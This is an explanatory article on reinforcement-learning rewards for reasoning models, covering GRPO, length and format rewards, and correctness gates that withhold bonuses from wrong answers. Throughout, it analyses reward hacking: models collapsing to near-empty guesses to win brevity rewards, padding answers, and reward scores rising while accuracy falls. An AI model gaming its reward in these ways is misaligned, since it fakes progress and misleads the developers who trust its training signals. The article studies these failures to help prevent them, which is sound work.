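# Correctness gating of rewards for reasoning models and reward hacking

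## How reasoning models are trained with rewards

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many developers also reward other qualities, such as a short response or well-argued steps, and must decide whether a wrong answer can still earn this extra reward. A correctness gate is a rule that withholds the extra reward from wrong answers.

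The written working is the model's chain of thought. It can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its first reasoning models, gives an unusually clean example of training with rewards. DeepSeek's researchers started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of showing it worked solutions. They asked it to write its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following that format. During training, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although the researchers did not reward length. Both accuracy and length jumped when they doubled the maximum response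 length to 65,536 tokens.

The policy is the model being trained. Given a problem $q$, it assigns each possible response $o$ a probability $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A rollout is one complete response, including both reasoning and answer, sampled from the policy. The verifier is the automatic check that marks a rollout correct or incorrect. In mathematics, it compares the final answer, which the model has to put in a box, with a reference answer. In programming, it runs the code against prepared tests.

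*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest form of the resulting reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The chain of thought does not affect the reward.

### One training step

The algorithm behind most of the work discussed here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with other rollouts for the same problem. One step goes like this:

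1. The policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts for one problem. DeepSeek used 64 per problem in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*.
2. The verifier gives each rollout its reward $r_i$, which is 0 or 1.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each $r_i$.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. This yields the advantage of each rollout:

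$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

5. The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

For the last step, Wen and colleagues give a simplified formula that is enough for most purposes:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

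The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so that rollout $o_i$ becomes more likely. The advantage sets how far to move, and its sign sets whether to move towards that rollout or away from it. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so a decisive step and a pointless detour in the same correct response get the same push. (The full objective has two brakes as well. One, clipping, removes the gain from moving a probability too far in a single update. The other penalises drift away from a fixed reference model, and some developers switch it off.)

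Take a group of eight rollouts, four of them correct. The mean reward is 0.5. Each correct rollout lies 0.5 above it and each incorrect one 0.5 below, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1 for the correct rollouts and −1 for the incorrect ones.[^1]

An incorrect rollout received a reward of 0, but the update pushes it down as hard as it pushes a correct one up, because a rollout's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, or all eight are incorrect, the model learns nothing from them, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) points out that the training signal therefore disappears for problems that are much too easy or much too hard. Between those extremes, dividing by the standard deviation gives problems of different difficulty different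 weight, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts among GRPO's biases.

### Why developers add other rewards

Suppose that one of the four correct rollouts is 50 tokens long and another is 5,000. Both get an advantage of +1 because the 0/1 reward depends only on correctness, even though the longer one costs more and takes more time to generate.

Models trained with plain GRPO can write longer responses than a problem needs, which researchers call overthinking. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after plain GRPO and after ordinary training on worked solutions. Averaged over five benchmarks, the GRPO model was more accurate (39.3% against 34.4%) but wrote longer responses (745 tokens against 518). Some of the extra length presumably improved accuracy, but some was unnecessary. Asked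 where $x^2/(x-3)^2 \ge 0$ holds, the GRPO model worked through a numbered analysis with a separate check at $x = 0$, when it is enough to notice that squares are never negative and that the expression is undefined at $x = 3$.

A 0/1 reward also carries no direct information about the steps. Wen and colleagues observe that base models often reach correct answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning, and the verifier pays for those answers in full. They argue that training favours sound reasoning anyway, on average. Let a sound chain of thought lead to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and an unsound one with a lower probability $\beta$, and let $p_c$ be the share of sound chains. For large groups, the expected advantages are then

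$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{(sound)}, \qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{(unsound)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $p_c = 0.5$, that makes about +0.61 and −0.61. The averages hide the lucky cases, though. An unsound chain that happens to end in the right answer gets about +0.82 in this example, the same as every other correct rollout. And everything hangs on the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which shrinks wherever guessing works well, for instance on a question with two possible answers.

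Plain GRPO does not always lengthen responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), which concerns questions about sound recordings, response length under plain GRPO fell almost to zero as the model shifted to terse answers with no reasoning trace. Adding a reward for substantive reasoning steps countered this, but without a length penalty, responses then grew uncontrollably. Length stayed stable only when the reward and the penalty were combined. There can therefore be reasons to push for longer or shorter responses, and the correctness reward does neither reliably.

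An auxiliary reward is any reward that developers add to the correctness reward. Three kinds are common. A length reward favours shorter responses, through either a bonus for brevity or a penalty for length. A format reward checks the layout. *DeepSeek-R1* added one for putting the reasoning between designated tags and gave it the same weight as the correctness reward. A process reward scores the reasoning itself. In the version *DeepSeekMath* tried, a separately trained model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it, so tokens in the same rollout can receive different advantages.

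An auxiliary reward, one for something other than correctness, can lower accuracy even when it works as intended. DeepSeek's first model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so for its successor the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek used the reward anyway because it made the text more readable.

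Developers usually combine rewards by adding them up and feeding the sum into the advantage formula, according to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). They can weight the terms, but Liu and colleagues found that weights do not reliably have the expected effect. If one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises that one whatever its weight. This matters a great deal when brevity is rewarded, because stopping early is far easier than solving a competition problem. One remedy they discuss is to give the easier reward only once the harder one has reached a threshold, which is a correctness gate when the harder reward is correctness.

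### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward was meant to serve. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They consider two reward functions, which one can think of as the true reward and the proxy that training actually optimises. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

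$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

so that a move from one policy to the other improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the second robot. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans fewer rooms can never score higher than one that cleans more. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless, but only for a limited set of policies. When the set includes every policy that chooses its actions with some probability, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies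 identically. A language model is a probabilistic policy, so a developer should probably assume that any simplified reward is hackable in principle. The definition does not cover whether training will find the exploit.

Training sometimes raises the reward without improving performance on the intended task. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a run in which the score from a learned model of helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Partly for this reason, its developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. Models also often exploit rewards that depend on answer length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the most familiar form, in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores long answers higher and the policy learns to pad its answers.

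Correctness gates matter when a developer wants correct answers with less waste and adds a reward for brevity. The model can earn this reward by cutting repetition, as the developer intended, or by guessing an answer immediately without working through the problem. Guessing earns a brevity reward at least as large as cutting repetition does.

Nearly the same thing happened when Wang and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B, another small open model, with a length reward from earlier work. The average response fell from 697.0 tokens under plain GRPO to 9.1, which leaves room for little more than an answer. Average accuracy fell from 15.9% to 9.5%. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, accuracy dropped from 28.8% to 10.0%. On GPQA, a test with four options per question, the model still got 25.8%, about what blind guessing would yield. Wang and colleagues call this pattern length collapse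 and treat it as reward hacking. However, this length reward already scored correct and incorrect responses on separate scales, so the collapse cannot be attributed simply to a bonus that ignored correctness.

A very short response does not prove reward hacking. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to pick the better of two research ideas, with rewards for the right label and the right format but none for length. Late in training, the responses grew much longer and the reward crashed. The responses then shrank to 9 tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to roughly its earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking, which is accurate if the goal was a reasoned judgement, because the model stopped giving reasons and the reward did not penalize that. But the model lost little by dropping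 the reasoning if the goal was only a correct label.

Token counts alone cannot show why a response is short. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about a phone-sized model that predicts what a shopper will search for next. A response may be short because the shopper's intent is obvious, or because the model guessed a popular search without using the input. A reward based only on brevity would be the same in both cases.

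[^1]: Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when they compute the standard deviation, which makes the advantages about ±0.94 and changes nothing else in the example.

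## What a correctness gate is and the forms it takes

A correctness gate is a small change to the formula that combines rewards. Let $c$ be the verifier's mark for a response, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Let $a$ be the response's score for something else, such as brevity, and let $w$ be the weight that the developer gives to that score. Without a gate, the total reward is a plain sum:

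$$R_{\text{sum}} = c + w\,a$$

A gate multiplies the auxiliary term by $c$ as well:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = c + w\,c\,a$$

The two rewards differ by $w(1-c)a$, which is zero when the answer is correct, so the gate only removes the auxiliary reward from incorrect responses.

Suppose the brevity score is $a = 1 - \ell/L$, where $\ell$ is the length of the response in tokens and $L$ is the maximum length, here 10,000. With $w = 0.5$, the rewards are:

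| Response | Brevity score $a$ | Plain sum | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Correct, 8,000 tokens | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Incorrect, 1,000 tokens | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Incorrect, 8,000 tokens | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, a model that cannot solve a problem earns more by giving up early (0.45) than by trying at length (0.10). The gate removes that incentive. In both columns, every right answer earns more than every wrong one, but for the plain sum this depends on the weight. At $w = 1.5$, the short wrong answer would earn 1.35 and the long correct one 1.30. With the gate, a wrong answer cannot earn more than a right one at any weight, provided $a$ is never negative.

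### Variants of the gate

The formula above is a hard gate. Developers have also used looser gates, gates that block only bonuses, and gates that depend on the whole problem. In the table below, $s$ is a correctness score that can take any value from 0 to 1, $\rho$ is the pass rate on the problem, and $\lambda$ is a length score that is positive for short responses and negative for long ones.

| Form | Auxiliary term | What a wrong answer can get from it |
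|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | $w\,c\,a$ | Nothing |
| Threshold gate | $w\,a$ if $s \ge t$, otherwise 0 | Nothing if $s$ is below $t$ |
| Soft gate | $w\,g(s)\,a$, where $g$ rises with $s$ | Part of the reward |
| One-sided gate | $w\lambda$ if correct, $w\min(0,\lambda)$ if incorrect | Penalties only |
| Pass-rate gate | $w\,h(\rho)\,c\,a$, where $h$ rises with $\rho$ | Nothing |

The threshold gate that Liu and colleagues discuss replaces the easier reward $r_k$ with

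$$r_k' = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,r_l \ge t\,],$$

where $r_l$ is the harder reward, $t$ is the threshold, and the last factor is 1 if $r_l$ reaches $t$ and 0 if it does not.

If $r_l$ is a 0/1 correctness reward and $t = 1$, this is just the hard gate. The choice of threshold matters when correctness comes in degrees, as in programming, where code can pass some tests and fail others.

Liu and colleagues trained a model on coding problems with three rewards: the share of tests that the code passed, a reward of 1 for staying within a target length, and a reward of 1 for code that compiled and ran without errors. The model received the length reward only if the code passed every test. If the three rewards have equal weight, a program that runs without errors, meets the length target and passes nine of ten tests earns 0.9 + 0 + 1 = 1.9. The same program would earn 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 if it passed all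 ten. Passing the last test therefore adds 1.1 to the total, while passing each of the others adds 0.1.

The gate on the length reward is still hard even with this partial credit, because the program with one failed test gets 0.9 for being nearly correct but nothing for being short. The gate would be soft if the developers multiplied the length reward by the share of tests passed. They could also lower the threshold to 0.9, but then the nearly correct program would get the whole length reward, and fixing the last bug would add only 0.1.

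Soft gates make the most sense for rewards that score the reasoning. A hard gate gives zero reward both to a derivation that goes wrong in its last line and to complete nonsense. If every rollout in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing about which attempt came closest. A soft gate restores some of that information, but it also rewards reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The general formula in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), multiplies the auxiliary rewards by a function of the goal reward and adds the result to the goal reward. For a search agent, Verma bases that function on the F1 score, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference.

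Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, compared a hard gate, a soft gate and no gate for a process reward in mathematics. A second language model acted as judge and scored the reasoning $p$ from 1 to 5. With the hard gate, the reward was

$$R = c\left(0.6 + 0.4\min\left(1, \tfrac{p}{4}\right)\right).$$

A correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1, because the lowest process score is 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 however good its reasoning looks. The soft gate let some wrong answers earn more than 0. The version without a gate was a weighted sum.

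### The length reward in Kimi k1.5

One of the earliest length rewards for reasoning models blocked bonuses for wrong answers but let penalties through. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, described it in January 2025 in their report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For each problem, they sampled a group of responses and scored the length $\ell_i$ of each one relative to the shortest and longest in the group:

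$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

Each response gets a length score $\lambda_i$, which is 0.5 for the shortest response, −0.5 for the longest, and 0 for one halfway between them. A correct response receives $\lambda_i$ as its length reward, while an incorrect one receives $\min(0, \lambda_i)$. The researchers added the weighted length reward to the correctness reward only after an initial phase of training without a length penalty, because the penalty could slow early progress.

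In a group whose responses range from 1,000 to 9,000 tokens, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a length reward of 0, while a correct one of the same length gets 0.5. A wrong answer of 9,000 tokens gets −0.5, the same as a correct one. A short wrong answer therefore earns no bonus, but shortening a long one still reduces its penalty until it reaches the midpoint of 5,000 tokens. If the longest responses get shorter during training, the midpoint falls, and a length that previously had no penalty can start to receive one.

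Wrong answers can also affect the rewards of correct ones, because the shortest and longest responses in the formula may be wrong. Suppose the responses in a group run from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens and a correct one has 4,000. Its length reward is about 0.33. If the group also contained a wrong guess of 100 tokens, that reward would drop to about 0.06. Gating what wrong answers earn doesn't prevent this, so the developer also has to leave wrong answers out of the length statistics.

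### Gates on the whole problem

A pass-rate gate makes the auxiliary reward depend on how often the model solves the problem. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) applies its length penalty only to the 20% of problems in each batch with the highest pass rates. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) uses a gradual gate. It trains an agent that searches for information before answering, and gives the efficiency reward less weight on questions the agent mostly gets wrong.

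The ordinary gate is still needed alongside this kind. On a problem with a 90% pass rate, one rollout in ten is wrong, and without the factor $c$ it would receive the brevity reward too. Dai and colleagues therefore give wrong answers zero reward in both modes.

### Weights, format rewards and priorities

Lowering $w$ does not stop training from favoring short wrong answers in the groups where the model does worst, those in which every rollout is wrong. At $w = 0.05$, the short wrong answer in the first example would earn 0.045 and the long one 0.01, both small next to the 1 for correctness. But when no rollout is correct, these small differences are the only ones left, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales them up again whatever the weight.

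A gate also makes it safe to use a large weight. *StructReward* (2026), which concerns reasoning over more than text alone, gives 0.25 for a correct answer and up to 0.75 for steps that match a reference solution. The full formula is

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,c + 0.75\,c\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}}),$$

where $R_{\text{fmt}}$ checks the format, $R_{\text{rule}}$ scores the steps, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ checks that the last step agrees with the stated answer. If all of these scores run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10 and a correct one at least 0.25. Without the factor $c$ in the last term, a wrong answer with perfect marks for its steps could earn about 0.96, while a well-formatted correct answer with no matching steps would earn 0.35.

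The format term in this formula has no gate, which is usually harmless. A response either follows the required layout or doesn't, and once all the rollouts in a group follow it, the reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out of the advantages. A brevity reward has no such limit, because a response can nearly always be shorter. Gating a format reward can even defeat its purpose. If the verifier can parse only boxed answers, every response it marks correct already has a box, so a gated reward for boxes would not help a model that hasn't yet learned to use them.

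Some developers gate format on correctness anyway. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a small model from the phone maker vivo whose training multiplies the answer reward by penalties for bad format and repetition. If a wrong answer earns 0, its format doesn't affect the reward. The same system uses an ordinary hard gate for the length reward.

A gate gives all wrong responses the same reward. A strict priority order instead ranks every correct response above every wrong one, then ranks the responses within each group by brevity, including the wrong ones. The plain sum already produces that order for single responses if $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $w$ is below 1.

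A reward formula can also contain a correctness gate without putting correctness first. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies an accuracy reward by a reward for staying below a token budget, and presents the result as a strict hierarchy with correctness on top. But a correct response over the budget gets zero, just like a wrong one. If all the correct responses in a group are over the budget, the model gets no reward for having solved the problem. *HMPO* considers adding the two rewards instead, which would give these responses a reward of 1, but rejects this as a less direct signal. Multiplying them makes the budget a second condition for success, which is defensible if the developer has no use for long answers.

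Even the standard gate can give a less accurate method a higher average reward. Suppose, again with $w = 0.5$, that the model can solve a problem in two ways. The long method takes 8,000 tokens and works 90% of the time, so its expected reward is $0.9 \times 1.10 = 0.99$. The short method takes 1,000 tokens and works 80% of the time, so its expected reward is $0.8 \times 1.45 = 1.16$. Training favours the short method, and would do so until its success rate fell below about 68%. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that conditioning one reward on another forces the model always to maximise the more important one first.

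Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, argue that a gated length penalty need not reduce accuracy, but only for an idealised model that can learn to give any chosen response to any problem with certainty. Such a model can settle on the shortest correct response, so it never has to trade reliability for length. The plain sum with a weight below 1 would also lead it to a correct response. The argument is therefore no reason to prefer a gate, and any advantage of the gate must come from problems that the model cannot solve reliably.

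### Bonuses, penalties and very long answers

Developers sometimes reward brevity and sometimes penalise length. With a gate, the two versions are

$$R_{\text{bonus}} = c + w\,c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right), \qquad R_{\text{penalty}} = c - w\,c\,\frac{\ell}{L}.$$

Both versions give wrong answers 0, but the bonus version gives every correct response $w$ more than the penalty version. Saving 100 tokens on a correct answer therefore raises the reward by the same amount in both, and only the margin between right and wrong answers differs. With $w = 0.3$, correct answers earn between 1 and 1.3 under the bonus and between 0.7 and 1 under the penalty. Length matters slightly more under the penalty because the same spread of 0.3 is larger relative to the margin.

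Even this difference is only a matter of choosing the weight. The bonus can be rewritten as

$$R_{\text{bonus}} = (1+w)\,c\left(1 - \frac{w}{1+w}\cdot\frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

which is a gated penalty with weight $w/(1+w)$, multiplied by a constant. Group normalisation cancels the constant. A bonus with weight 0.3 and a penalty with weight 0.23 thus produce the same advantages, as long as no other reward enters the sum.

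Without a gate, the two versions become equivalent once the group mean is subtracted, because the rewards $c + w(1 - \ell/L)$ and $c - w\ell/L$ differ by $w$ for every response, right or wrong. An ungated penalty therefore favours short wrong answers just as much as an ungated bonus does, even though it never gives them a positive reward. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses such a penalty deliberately, on the grounds that a model should not waste tokens on a problem it cannot solve.

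Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, put gated and ungated rewards into a single formula:

$$r = c + \alpha\,c\,f(\ell) - \beta\,(1-c)\,f(\ell) + r_{\text{format}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the length reward for correct answers and $\beta$ the length penalty for wrong ones, so $\beta = 0$ gives a hard gate with an ungated format reward. With the paper's example $f(\ell) = 1 - \ell/L$, the $\beta$ term penalises short wrong answers most, whereas the paper's analysis of training assumes a penalty that grows with length. The paper also tests an ungated reward, $c - 0.3\,\ell/L$, which does penalise wrong answers more as they get longer.

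One common gated penalty can rank correct answers below wrong ones. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, discuss the reward

$$R = c\,(1 - \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant. This meets the definition of a hard gate, since the length term is zero for every wrong answer. But the reward for a correct answer reaches zero at $\ell = 1/\gamma$ and is negative beyond that, so a longer correct answer scores below a wrong one. If $\gamma$ is 1/10,000, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens earns −0.2. A model could do better by getting the problem wrong.

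The problem is worst on hard questions, where long reasoning is most useful. The small reasoning model that Peng and colleagues started from averaged 1,683 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 12,158 on the 2025 AIME. With $\gamma$ at 1/10,000, a correct response of average length would earn 0.83 on GSM8K and −0.22 on AIME. A much smaller $\gamma$ would keep the reward for correct AIME responses positive but would barely penalize length on GSM8K.

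For a gate to keep every correct answer above every wrong one, the weighted auxiliary score $w\,a$ has to stay above −1. Arora and Zanette achieve this by limiting the penalty:

$$R = c\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{\sigma_\ell}\right)\right), \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of *correct* responses to the same problem, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, even a very long correct answer earns at least 0.8. A 12,000-token solution no longer incurs a large penalty just because the problem is hard, since the formula compares its length only with those of other correct solutions to that problem.

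## Why very short reasoning pays without a gate

A gate matters on problems where shorter reasoning leads to more wrong answers. On these problems, whether the model gets more reward by reasoning less depends partly on whether wrong answers also receive the brevity bonus.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a model can respond to a problem in two ways. It can reason at length, which gives a correct answer with probability $p_L$ and an average brevity score of $a_L$. Or it can reason briefly, perhaps hardly at all, with probability $p_S$ and average score $a_S$. The argument for a gate then rests on four premises:

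1. Long reasoning is more accurate, so $p_L > p_S$.
2. Short reasoning gets the higher brevity score, so $a_S > a_L$.
3. Within each way of responding, right and wrong answers get the same brevity score on average.
4. Training shifts the model towards whichever way of responding earns more on average.

The fourth premise follows from the update rule in the simplest case. Let $x$ be the share of short responses, and let $R_S$ and $R_L$ be the average rewards of short and long ones. If a single parameter, the log-odds of a short response, controls the choice, the update changes it in proportion to

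$$x(1-x)(R_S - R_L).$$

Whether training makes short responses more or less common depends only on whether short or long responses have the higher average reward. The factor $x(1-x)$ is tiny when the model almost never responds briefly, so a model that usually writes thousands of tokens may take a while to shift toward guessing, even when guessing gets more reward.

Without a gate, the average reward is $p + w\,a$, where $w$ is the weight on brevity as before. Short reasoning therefore wins when

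$$w(a_S - a_L) > p_L - p_S.$$

With a gate, a response earns the bonus only when it is correct, so the average reward is $p(1 + w\,a)$, and short reasoning wins when

$$p_S(1 + w\,a_S) > p_L(1 + w\,a_L).$$

If short reasoning never produces a right answer, then $p_S = 0$ and the gated condition can't hold, because its left side is zero. The ungated condition still holds whenever $p_L < w(a_S - a_L)$, which is true of any problem that is hard enough even for long reasoning. If brevity scores are never negative, then for any $p_S$, adding a gate never makes short reasoning win where it would otherwise have lost.

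Take $w = 0.3$, $a_S = 1$ and $a_L = 0$:

| Problem | Chance of success, long / short | Plain sum, long / short | With gate, long / short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.25 / 0 | 0.25 / **0.30** | **0.25** / 0 |
| Medium | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.60 / **0.70** | **0.60** / 0.52 |
| Easier | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.90 / **1.05** | 0.90 / **0.975** |

On the hard problem, the plain sum gives an average reward of 0.25 to long responses, which are right a quarter of the time, and 0.30 to short responses, which are always wrong. As the model switches from long to short, its average reward rises while its accuracy falls to zero, so someone watching only the reward curve would think training was going well. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For that symptom, the handbook refers readers to its chapters on reward hacking and the correctness gate.

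On the easier problem, short reasoning gets a higher reward than long reasoning with or without the gate. Its 1.05 under the plain sum consists of 0.75 for correctness, 0.225 in bonuses on right answers and 0.075 in bonuses on wrong ones. The gate removes only the bonuses on wrong answers, which leaves 0.975, still more than the 0.90 for long reasoning.

A smaller weight can't replace the gate. At $w = 0.1$, the model has no incentive to give up on the hard problem in the table, since 0.10 is less than 0.25. But it still has an incentive to give up on a problem it solves 5% of the time, and if it gives up on such problems early in training, it may never learn to solve them.

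The third premise is the least realistic, because wrong attempts can easily differ in length from right ones. It matters only for the gated formula. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a paper on controlling response length, write out the general identity, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,a] = \mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[a] + \operatorname{Cov}(c, a).$$

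The covariance is positive if the correct responses tend to be the shorter ones, and zero under the third premise. The gated inequality accounts for it if $a_S$ and $a_L$ stand for the average scores of *correct* short and long responses. The conclusion about worthless guesses still holds, because a way of responding that never succeeds produces no correct responses to reward.

The argument also assumes that the model can reason briefly on one problem and at length on the next. If the model instead learns one habit for all problems, the gate does less to preserve accuracy on hard problems. Suppose a tenth of the training problems are like the hard one in the table and the rest are like the easier one. With the gate, a model that always reasons briefly earns 0.878 on average, and one that always reasons at length earns 0.835. Training would favour the short habit, and the model would fail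 all the hard problems, even though it earns nothing for them.

### How much accuracy the gate gives up

With $a_S = 1$ and $a_L = 0$, the gated condition simplifies to

$$\frac{p_L - p_S}{p_L} < \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

Short reasoning therefore earns more reward as long as the relative loss of accuracy is below $w/(1+w)$, which is 23% at $w = 0.3$ and 50% at $w = 1$. For other brevity scores $a_S$ and $a_L$, the limit is $w(a_S - a_L)/(1 + w\,a_S)$.

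Without a gate, short reasoning can have a success rate up to $w$ lower than long reasoning, or 30 percentage points at $w = 0.3$, and still earn as much reward. On a problem where long reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, short reasoning has to succeed at least 69% of the time with the gate and at least 60% without it, a small difference. Where long reasoning succeeds 25% of the time, short reasoning has to succeed at least 19% of the time with the gate, but without the gate it earns more reward even if it never succeeds.

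These figures are the largest losses that can pay, and the actual loss may be much smaller, or there may be none. Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length,

$$R = r \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}},$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\ell$ is the length of the response, and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group. When $r$ is 0 or 1, this is a hard gate. Compared with a response of average length, an extremely short one can be up to $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ less accurate and still win, which is 25% at the setting they chose, $\alpha = 0.33$. Yet their 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate than one trained with plain GRPO (60.1% against 57.1% on the 2024 AIME) while using 7,923 tokens per response instead of 11,079. At $\alpha = 1$, where a response can lose half its accuracy and still break even, they found much shorter responses and little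 improvement over the starting model.

Arora and Zanette found that the weight $\alpha$ had a similar effect when they trained two small reasoning models for 100 steps with their gated penalty. Larger weights led to shorter responses and lower accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the larger model's responses to the competition-style MATH problems became 30% shorter and accuracy fell by 1%. At the highest setting, 0.4, accuracy fell noticeably more. Arora and Zanette attribute this to length falling too fast for the model to adapt. The break-even condition offers a different explanation, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

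Their models also shortened their reasoning most on easy problems, as expected from the break-even condition. Models trained at $\alpha = 0.2$ used 77% fewer tokens than those trained at $\alpha = 0$ on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 22% fewer on AIME. This suggests that a model can learn to reason at different lengths for different problems, at least when their difficulty differs this much.

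*Learning When to Stop* (2025) proposes applying the length penalty only to correct answers, to keep the model from trading accuracy for brevity. The penalty is centred on zero within each group, so the reward added to shorter correct answers equals the reward taken from longer ones. A group's total reward can then rise only if more of its answers are correct.

That is true of the total, but GRPO compares the rollouts in a group with one another. Take the easier problem from the table, with half of the responses short. The average brevity score among the correct responses is about 0.45, so a short response still receives more reward on average, $0.75 \times (1 + 0.3 \times 0.55) \approx 0.87$, than a long one, $0.90 \times (1 - 0.3 \times 0.45) \approx 0.78$. Each update therefore favours short responses. Once every response is short, the length terms cancel and the average reward is 0.75,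 lower than the 0.90 the model would receive if every response were long. Centring does not remove the trade-off under this kind of training, although it makes the loss visible in the average reward.

### A 4,000-token limit with and without a gate

In an experiment that closely fits this argument, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained small reasoning models for 500 steps on competition-level mathematics. A response earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 more for staying within 4,000 tokens, and every response was cut off at 8,000. They used both GRPO and their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them up.

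With this length reward, $a_S$ is 1 for responses within the limit, $a_L$ is 0 for the others, and $w$ is 1. Without a gate, staying within the limit raises the expected reward unless it lowers accuracy by 100 percentage points, so it practically always raises the expected reward.

The experiment does not test whether a model will stop reasoning, because a response of 3,900 tokens earns the same length reward as one of 10. Rewards that compare lengths within a group, by contrast, favor the shortest response however short the others are. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that such comparisons can lead to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues credit it, among other earlier papers, with making an easy reward conditional on a harder one.

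DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached the maximum length reward within about 100 steps with both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness reward dropped. Correctness then recovered, more strongly with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

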